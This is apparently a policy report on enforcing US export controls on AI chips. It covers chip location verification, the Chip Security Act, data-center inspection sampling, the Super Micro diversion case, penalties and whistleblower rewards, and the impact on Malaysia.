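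*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It still concludes that the best available approach is timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

Export enforcement doesn't need real-time tracking, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation to work on a large scale. Testing 10 million chips 100 times a day would take about 11,600 challenges a second, a modest load for a network of servers. Keeping the register accurate and investigating missing chips would be harder. The article's concern about cooperation is valid for these tasks, since chips change hands abroad.

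Some chips will disappear from the system for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Johor operator would replace about 18 chips a year. It would have to report each replacement and account for the old chip. If 400 chips stopped responding in one week, hardware failure would be an unlikely cause.

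It is also unclear who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the landmark servers and that exporters or users start the test when BIS asks. CSET recommends a BIS-certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the better argument, because a chip maker that finds thousands of its chips in China has evidence against its own customers and possibly itself. CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often it is resold.

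### Other ways to establish a location

| Method | Precision | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Tens to hundreds of kilometers | The chip's key and the landmark servers |
| Satellite positioning | A few meters | The receiver, its antenna and the signal |
| Software reports | A building, if the report is true | The operator's software |
| Periodic certification | A building, if the statement is true | The company that signs it |

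Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is by far the most precise method, but it works badly inside a data center, where walls and metal racks block the signal. The operator would have to connect each receiver to an outdoor antenna. Because a receiver only picks up signals, someone could also fake its location with a transmitter next to the antenna that imitates the satellites. IAPS considers a location estimated from the timing of a chip's replies much harder to fake than one from GPS, and precise enough for export enforcement.

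Software can report a server's internet address or list the chips in each rack. These reports are good for catching honest mistakes, but an internet address shows only where a connection appears to enter the network, and a proxy can change that. If the chip signs the report, the signature identifies the chip but not its location. The time the chip takes to reply to a message gives evidence of how far away it is.

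With periodic certification, a company signs a statement every few months that it still has all its chips. This costs almost nothing and suits a large cloud provider that keeps a live inventory, but a front company would sign the statement even if it had diverted its chips.

These methods do little for chips in transit, which have no power or network connection and so cannot reply to a challenge until someone installs them. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which quotes Reuters. Such a device can follow a crate from the warehouse, but agents have to choose the right crates to track.

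### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. The customer installs a small program on its servers. The program sends readings such as power use, memory traffic, temperature and errors to a service that Nvidia hosts. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, grouped by site. Nvidia says the program can only read data and cannot change how a chip works.

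Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also indicate which country the chips are in. However, the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the location feature would time messages between the chips and Nvidia's servers. It was to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, because their attestation is stronger. The Johor operator's H100s might therefore have to wait for the feature, even though a prototype for them exists.

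The tool's main weakness for export enforcement is that the customer controls the software and can hide a server by leaving the software off it or removing it later. The data goes to Nvidia and the customer, and BIS doesn't receive it automatically. The tool is therefore much more useful to an honest company looking for missing equipment than to an official who suspects the owner.

Nvidia can make monitoring compulsory by contract, as it already does for companies seeking its cloud partner status. BIS could also make monitoring a condition of a license for exports to Malaysia, without waiting for Congress. It would need to specify how often each chip must respond to a check, who receives the results and what happens if a chip misses a check.

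### Weak points and proposed defenses

The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key, a computer in Johor could send fast, correctly signed replies for a chip in Shenzhen. Hardware protection makes copying difficult but not impossible. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Nvidia's chips store their keys differently, but the result suggests that keys may be at risk in any system that gives an attacker unlimited physical access.

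Giving every chip its own key limits the damage from stolen keys, because a thief has to extract 4,096 keys to hide 4,096 chips. The verifier can cancel a key it knows is stolen, and the manufacturer can repair some flaws with new firmware. An inspector can also stand next to a chip and have it sign a number. If the inspector controls the connection, another machine with a copied key cannot answer in its place.

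An operator might also relay the challenge from a computer in Johor to a chip in China and send back the answer. The extra distance makes the reply arrive too late, provided the verifier bases its time limit on the speed of light. The relay could work only against a limit based on typical internet speeds, since a private high-speed line can be much faster.

The landmark servers are also a target, because anyone who controls one can report false reply times. The network operator can reduce this risk by protecting the servers and comparing results from several of them, so that one corrupted server cannot by itself confirm that a chip is where it should be.

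The most obvious weakness is that a smuggler can keep the chips from contacting the landmark servers, since they can calculate without them. If the Johor operator shipped fifty servers to Shenzhen, those 400 chips would stop responding, and BIS would know that they were unaccounted for but not where they were. So the system needs a deadline, say 30 days, after which the operator has to explain why each chip has not responded and may face an inspection. New chips also need a deadline for their first check-in. In the Keelung case, the declared data center allegedly lacked the electricity to run the servers, so they could not all have checked in from there.

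Some lawful customers keep their machines offline for security. BIS could let them use on-site inventories instead, but it should agree to this before delivery so that customers can't later use a closed network as an excuse for missing chips.

Older chips without the feature are the hardest to fix. New firmware can add timed replies if the chip already has a protected key, but the owner must install it, which a smuggler will not do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two, which would work for chips of any age. CSET ranks mail-in checks below timed replies, but physical checks are the only strong option for chips that cannot sign replies, and there is no remote remedy for those already in China.

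None of these defenses shows who is using a chip, as Tech Policy Press also stresses. Customer checks and workload monitoring are meant to do that.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to mandate some kind of verification for exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill called for "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export and for exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version.

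The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the indictment in the Super Micro case. *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. Lawmakers often attach proposals to it to avoid a separate vote in both chambers.

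Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give Commerce 210 days to study the available mechanisms and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue a final rule. If the president signed it on December 31, 2026, the report would be due by July 29, 2027, the proposed regulations by September 27, and the final rule by December 31.

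The final rule would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. The text lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
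- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- other methods, or combinations, that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Act would therefore not necessarily lead to chips tracking their own location. The text allows the mechanisms to vary by region and company, so Commerce could require timed replies in Malaysia and accept inventories in Japan. It could also require very little, because the June text limits the duty to whatever is consistent with the department's own recommendations. If Commerce recommended only yearly inventories, it would probably have met that duty.

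The text also allows Commerce to record the location and current user of every covered chip, and to require the companies involved to supply this information. The record could become the register needed for checks based on timed replies. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, after giving them reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. From the second year, Commerce would assess possible improvements each year and could require stronger mechanisms. Lawful buyers could also benefit, because the department may recommend looser export rules for chips with the mechanisms.

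Commerce could not use the Act to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks, which effectively rules out compulsory satellite receivers. The Act also would not apply to chips in the United States, and Commerce could waive its requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. The new requirement would probably not apply to the Johor chips if they arrived before the final rule, unless the operator later sold them.

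*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal experience, criticizes the Act's long deadlines and its use of the word "periodic". An operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could still require surprise visits, since "periodic" doesn't rule them out.

The semiconductor industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, as Newsroom America reports. His account is weak evidence on its own, because he sponsors the bill and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia had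 confirmed months earlier that its own software could indicate a chip's country, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, since nobody has run the method against determined smugglers.

In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to include the Act in their defense bill along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on the senator's website. Democrats then blocked debate on the defense bill for unrelated reasons. After the Nvidia controversy in November, more Republicans backed tighter chip controls, possibly enough to override a presidential veto, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott supported the chip measures for the first time, according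 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, the Act is not law, and exporters have no general duty to verify where the chips they sold are.

### The dispute over back doors

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a weaker chip it designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way around a computer system's normal protections. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had a back door.

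Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and should not. He argued that a built-in means of control gives hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that had a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and buyers did not trust it.

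Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch, since an attacker who took control of one could shut down hospitals and power companies as well as smugglers. It is weaker against a location check. In a timed reply, the landmark server sends a random number and receives a signature, but it cannot access the customer's data or stop the chip. Supporters can also point out that the Act's rules of construction exclude requirements that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and that attestation is already a selling point of confidential computing.

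The check would still add some risk, because the firmware that answers outside messages is new code and will have bugs. Avellar and Grunewald would give it only a limited interface with the rest of the chip. Publishing the code would let customers confirm that it only answers these messages. The central register may be a more valuable target, because a list of where millions of AI chips are would interest any foreign intelligence service. A verifier could reduce that risk by storing each chip's city rather than its street address, and by keeping customer names in a separate database.

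Supporters see location verification as a condition for selling chips widely. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the United States should verify where exported chips go instead of trusting buyers. GeoComply sells location verification, so it has a financial interest in the bill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made a similar case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and they consider adding geolocation to firmware a manageable technical task compared with enforcing the controls. A separate question is whether foreign customers would buy chips that must respond to an American server.

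Beijing has not accepted these assurances. After the plan to add the three bills to the defense bill became public in July 2026, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has its own reasons to object, since the checks would make it harder for Chinese buyers to get smuggled chips. But its concern about remote shutdown could become more realistic. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever grants that permission could stop the chip from running, and Reber's objection would then apply in full.

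## Inspecting data centers and acting on what is found

If 400 chips in Johor stop responding to a landmark server, BIS cannot tell from Washington whether the operator has sold them or a builder has cut a cable, so someone has to inspect the site. When US officials do this, BIS calls it an end-use check. Sellers and outside auditors can carry out similar inspections if the sales contract gives them the right.

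### What a sound inspection involves

The inspector should not benefit from a favorable finding. BIS officials meet that standard, and an outside auditor can too if neither the buyer nor the seller's sales staff chooses the auditor. BIS could assign auditors from a list and pay them from a common fund that sellers contribute to.

Inspectors also need to know what hardware the data center should contain. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator supply the license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Inspectors should also get the serial numbers from the server maker, because a dishonest operator can leave a missing server off its inventory.

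An operator who is asked for documents can tell that a visit is coming. BIS could avoid this by collecting the documents every quarter, whether or not it plans a visit, and then giving a day's notice of any visit. The operator would have time to arrange an escort but not to bring servers back from China.

On site, the inspector draws a random sample from the list and walks to each server. The label should match the list and show no sign of tampering. The inspector then connects a laptop and has the chips sign a fresh random number, which a copied label cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first and confirming with this cryptographic proof. They also want inspectors to check that the equipment works, which a short test calculation on all eight chips would show. Picking a few servers from the racks and looking for them on the list can also uncover machines that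 the operator never declared.

An inspector cannot run these tests on servers that are still in their boxes, and lawful operators sometimes store new servers while builders finish a data hall. The inspector can pick some boxes at random, have the staff run those servers on a test bench, and return when the rest are installed. An operator that has kept hundreds of servers in boxes for six months should have to explain why it bought them.

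A clean result is valid only for the day of the visit, so the inspector has to return at a time the operator cannot predict. Video can fill some of the gaps between visits. In one method Avellar and Grunewald describe, an employee carries a camera through the hall, follows the auditor's instructions and holds up a code the auditor just chose. They warn that software can now generate convincing fake video in real time, so video is better as a supplement to visits than as a replacement.

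Inspections also cover only the sites inspectors know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Similarly, an inspector who finds all 512 servers in Johor learns nothing about a second order the same owners placed through another company.

### How many servers to check

Suppose 26 of the 512 servers are missing and the inspector checks 55 at random. The chance that all 55 are present is:

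486/512 × 485/511 × … × 432/458 ≈ 0.048

There is one fraction for each server checked. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The sample has to be much larger if fewer servers are missing:

| Servers missing | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 28 | 5% |
| 26 | 55 | 11% |
| 5 | 230 | 45% |
| 1 | 487 | 95% |

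Checking 55 servers at ten minutes each takes about nine hours, and checking 230 takes more than 38. The sample of 55 would hardly grow at a bigger site. If 5% of 5,120 servers were missing, the inspector would still need to check fewer than 60. Sampling therefore takes much less time to detect large-scale diversion than to detect the loss of a few machines.

Repeat visits help detect small losses. If five servers are missing, one sample of 55 has only a 43% chance of including at least one of them, but four visits with fresh samples have a 90% chance. These figures assume that the servers stay missing and that the operator cannot predict the samples.

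A missing server may be away for repair, so its absence doesn't prove diversion. The inspector should ask for the repair papers, confirm them with the workshop and, if any doubt remains, count every server at the site.

All these figures assume that the inspector recognizes a missing server. If the operator has put a replica in its place and the inspector checks only labels, the chance of finding a gap is zero even if the inspector checks all 512 servers, so a better test of each server helps far more than a bigger sample. If the inspector notices one replica in ten and the site has 26 replicas, a sample of 55 servers would expose the fraud only about 25% of the time, and a check of every server would expose it 94% of the time.

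### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors say a group of smugglers deceived inspectors in Southeast Asia this way. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, the California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. In the alleged scheme, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

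Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. In the March announcement, prosecutors valued the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers.

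In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the machines displayed were non-working replicas and that the real ones were already in China. One auditor was allegedly off-site at the time, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and Sun gave him photos and videos of the replicas, according to KION, a California broadcaster.

Some of the same replicas allegedly appeared again when the Commerce Department came to inspect. On December 18, 2025, the day before the visit, a camera recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to a Commerce officer. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection. The arrests came three months later.

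Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12 and reports that he must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 2027.

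Of the other two men, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw's next court date is in May 2027. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and connected the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling. *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (US Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed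 and its customers. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. They do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of direct involvement.

The new charges, summarized in the newsletter article *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), also describe how a company can get around a compliance hold. The server maker put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, but Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao, and a Southeast Asian company later received instructions to order 1,000 servers for a Chinese customer. Before the hold, when Megaspeed could not pass the maker's checks, a broker was asked to order more than 1,000 servers for it through a Japanese company. Either order would have been about twice the size of the one from Johor. A hold on one company does little if the same people can order under another name,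 so it should cover everyone known to be behind the order, including whoever is paying.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that the men deceived it and that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. Its independent directors hired a law firm, which brought in forensic accountants (Fortune, 2026). The company later dismissed several employees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

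### Where the inspections failed

Most of the alleged deceptions took advantage of a missing or weak inspection rule.

| Inspection rule | What prosecutors allege | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector is independent | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor | An auditor assigned by BIS or by directors with no role in sales |
| The inspector sees the machines in person | An auditor was elsewhere and received photos and videos | Two inspectors, who take their own photos with time and location |
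| The buyer has little time to prepare | The conspirators knew of the Commerce visit and prepared for it the day before | A few hours' notice, with free choice of rooms and racks |
| The chip's own key confirms its identity | Replicas carried serial-number stickers | A signed reply from every chip in the sample |
| The machine runs | The replicas did not work | A test calculation on the spot |
| The inspector knows who is answering questions | Sun posed as a law firm's assistant | A call to the firm, using a number from a public directory |
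| Records come from independent sources | False leases overstated the data center space | Confirmation from the landlord and the electricity company |
| A later visit tests the site afresh | Some replicas from August appeared again in December | A full technical test at every visit |

The table omits sample size because the sample was large enough. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers, many times more than it needed to find a 5% gap. If the team had tried to run even one replica in August 2025, it could have exposed the fraud seven months before the arrests.

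The Commerce visit in December added little to the first inspection because both relied on labels and so had the same weakness. Without that shared weakness, a second inspection by a different body would normally make the result much more reliable.

### How many inspections BIS can make

BIS has few people for such visits. In recent years it has had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2024 only one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Other American diplomats and visiting agents also make end-use checks. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 checks in 2023, a record at the time, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

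If inspecting a data center takes three working days, including travel and the report, an officer who works 200 days a year and does nothing else could inspect about 65 sites. That might be enough to visit the larger data centers in Malaysia and Singapore once a year, but not to make unannounced return visits or inspect the warehouses of dealers and freight companies.

BIS will probably get more money. Its whole budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and only part of that went to enforcement. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is outdated. New officers also take time to train, and they must be able to tell a working H100 server from a replica.

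Accredited private auditors could make many more visits. If an inspection of the Johor site cost $50,000, ten inspections would cost at most half a percent of the price of the chips. BIS would then need its own officers mainly to recheck a random share of the auditors' work and to visit the most suspicious sites. However, BIS would first have to set up an accreditation system, and a badly designed one could approve hundreds of lenient auditors.

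Until it has more inspectors, BIS should concentrate on sites with new owners, unexplained funding or chips that have stopped responding. It should still choose some sites at random, since smugglers will learn what attracts attention and try to look ordinary.

### After a gap in Johor

Suppose BIS licensed the Johor order because the lender turned out to be respectable. The seller has delivered the 512 servers and is about to ship a second batch. An inspector checks 55 servers and cannot find three, and the operator has no repair papers for them. A full count shows that 26 servers are missing, which held 208 chips worth between $5 million and $10 million.

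The seller should put the second batch on hold the same day. Its lawyers should secure emails, shipping records and access logs before anyone can delete them, and interview the staff who handled the order. The Super Micro case suggests that only compliance staff who report to the board should be able to lift the hold, because a sales executive who is part of the scheme could otherwise lift it.

The EAR's restrictions on handling diverted items also apply to the seller. Its technicians are not allowed to repair the 26 servers if they are found in another country, and even bringing them back may need BIS's permission first.

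The company then has to decide whether to tell the government. BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations and usually halves the starting amount of the fine if they do. Since 2024 it has also treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. The company normally sends a short first notice and has 180 days to give a full account. If the violation may have been willful, the company should also disclose it to the Justice Department, because disclosing to BIS alone does not qualify it for the department's separate leniency policy.

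A seller that was deceived may have broken no rule, but it still has good reason to report the missing servers. It will probably need BIS's approval for future exports to Malaysia, and BIS might otherwise learn about the missing servers from the inspector.

BIS can act before it has all the facts. It can suspend or revoke the license, which stops the rest of the delivery. It can also issue a renewable temporary denial order, usually without advance notice, that bars the operator from receiving American items for 180 days. For the longer term, BIS can propose adding the operator to the Entity List, which requires a majority vote by a committee from several government departments. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a mistaken listing can last a long time. The directors of a dishonest operator may start a new company, so investigators need to identify the people as well as the firm.

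### Fines, prison and loss of support

The maximum administrative fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a little under $400,000, whichever is higher. For the 26 servers, the maximum would be between $10 million and $21 million.

This may not be enough to deter smugglers, because most of them are not caught. Epoch estimates that only about 25% of smuggling comes to light. If BIS collected the maximum fine in every detected case, the expected fine would be:

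0.25 × 2 × value of the goods = half the value of the goods

A smuggler with a profit margin above 50% would still make money on average. At a detection rate of 10%, a margin above 20% would be enough. BIS also does not always collect the maximum, and a shell company may have no assets to seize.

Fines have more effect on established companies. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a license. BIS valued the drives at about $1.1 billion, so the fine was well under the legal maximum. But BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales.

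Prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine for the people involved, since a company cannot serve the sentence for them. A willful violation of the export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison, and the March indictment in the Super Micro case also charges smuggling and fraud conspiracies, which carry up to five years each. Prosecutors have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, while BIS can impose a fine without proving intent, so a careless seller is more likely to face a fine than a trial.

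The chip maker can also refuse to support diverted machines. Nvidia says it provides no service, support or updates for them. This makes a smuggled cluster harder and more expensive to run, particularly a large one, where parts fail every week. But the chips keep working with the software they already have, and others can repair them. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China that specialized in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, one of which said it fixed up to 500 a month.

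None of these penalties brings back the 208 chips. Police can seize them if they are still in a warehouse near Johor, but once they reach Shenzhen, neither American nor Malaysian authorities can. This is a good reason to inspect soon after delivery, when a smuggler may have moved only part of the order.

### Consent and prosecution abroad

American officers have no power to enter a data center in Malaysia without permission. They need the operator's consent, which BIS can demand as a license condition, and the host government must at least tolerate the visit. If local officials insist on several weeks' notice, the officers cannot make surprise visits. A standing agreement between the two governments could allow visits at a day's notice, with a Malaysian official present. A private auditor may find it easier to arrive unannounced if the operator has agreed by contract to allow it.

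Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS can act against a company whose government obstructs checks. If the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin to place the company on its Unverified List, which restricts trade with companies whose honesty BIS cannot confirm. After another 60 days, it can move to put the company on the Entity List. BIS wrote the policy with China in mind, and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce controls visits there. The policy punishes a company for its government's conduct, which is harsh if the company is innocent, but it gives the company a reason to press its government for access.

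Local law matters most when the suspects and the evidence are abroad. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. If someone shipped the 26 servers from Johor to China without a permit, Malaysian police could investigate a violation of their own law. The permit requirement does not cover computing power rented out over the network, so a Malaysian operator that rented 800 chips to a Chinese company without a US license might have violated only American law. Malaysian prosecutors would then have little reason to act.

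Singapore's government says it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case involved about $390 million of Dell and Super Micro servers, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that Singapore had also detained a former Megaspeed executive. Taiwanese prosecutors took a similar approach in the Keelung case, bringing charges of breach of trust and forgery.

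Fraud charges can make extradition easier, because a country usually extradites a suspect only if the conduct is a crime there too. Most countries punish fraud, but few punish violations of American license rules. But if the seller knew where the servers were going, the buyer did not deceive it, and prosecutors would need another offense. In the Super Micro case, Chang and Shao are fugitives. Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so an American conviction may depend on whether he chooses to travel.

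Commerce's November 2026 rule also puts pressure on host governments by threatening to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The threat is serious for Malaysia, which sells large quantities of electronics to the United States. If Commerce judged countries by their number of diversion cases, however, it could discourage governments from investigating, because those that investigated more would find more. Commerce would do better to judge countries by whether they admit inspectors, answer requests for records and bring charges when the evidence supports them.

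### Rewards for whistleblowers

People who work at a site all year can notice things that inspectors miss in a visit of a day or two. In the Super Micro case, warehouse workers, freight handlers, accountants and Company-1's executives could all have seen signs that the machines on display were fake. One of them could have told BIS more than its inspectors were likely to learn from the labels.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to come forward. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. A person whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of what the government collected. If BIS collected $15 million for the missing Johor servers, the reward would be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million, many years' pay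 for a warehouse worker. The bill would also require BIS to set up a secure public platform for reports, and it would protect people who report from retaliation and keep their information confidential. Known criminals and terrorists could not collect rewards, nor could federal employees acting as part of their jobs.

The bill would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. These deadlines would prevent BIS from quietly ignoring a tip, but they could strain its small staff if the rewards attracted thousands of reports. The bill appropriates no new money, so the fines would pay for rewards and running costs. Its sponsors modeled it on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011.

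Funding whistleblower rewards from fines suits cases against large American companies, which can pay the fines. It works less well against a shell company or a foreign operator, because a whistleblower could expose a $100 million scheme and receive nothing if the government collected no fine. Congress could address this by allowing a modest fixed reward whenever a tip leads to a conviction or the seizure of chips. American law also cannot easily protect an employee in Johor whose Malaysian employer dismisses them. When the Senate passed the bill, it still needed House approval and the president's signature.

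## What the safeguards do to lawful sales abroad

Lawful buyers face the same license reviews, customer checks and inspections as dishonest ones, and some may give up or buy elsewhere. The November 2026 rule is only a few weeks old, so nobody can yet count the sales it has delayed or prevented. The early evidence is mostly share prices, bankers' remarks and official statements. Older figures cover licensing and Nvidia's business in China.

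### What a wait costs

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a license application in fiscal year 2023 and denied about 2% of nearly 38,000 applications. Those figures cover every kind of controlled product, and an order for thousands of AI chips probably takes longer because several departments may want to know who will use them. The reviewing agencies have 90 days to decide or escalate a dispute, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of applications. The Abu Dhabi group G42 waited about six months between the preliminary agreement of May 2025 and the announcement of its approval, although governments spent some of that time negotiating.

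The Johor operator's 4,096 H100s bring in about $138,000 a day when each rents for $2 an hour and is busy 70% of the time. A 38-day wait would postpone about $5 million of income, a 90-day wait $12 million, and a six-month wait $25 million. The operator can still rent out the chips afterward, but H100s earn less as newer chips arrive, and it has to pay for an empty hall while it waits. Ten inspections at $50,000 each would cost only $500,000, so a lawful operator might prefer a fast review with strict inspections to a slow review with none. By hiring more reviewers, BIS could make licensing much cheaper for such companies without approving anyone it would now refuse.

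Compliance staff cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A team costing $400,000 a year would take up less than 1% of the Johor operator's revenue, but more than 6% for an operator with 512 chips.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of all approved investment. Its 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than 3,000 times what the Johor hall would need. Both figures include plans that may never be carried out, and many of the centers do not depend on advanced AI chips.

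Malaysia's government has cooperated while trying to negotiate. On November 18 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors clear direction, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing process and the rules on serving third parties. He said Malaysia had not received evidence that tenants of its data centers had illegally re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

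A few days later, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia moved to tell data centers not to host or serve any of them. These restrictions affect data center owners as well as cloud companies. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

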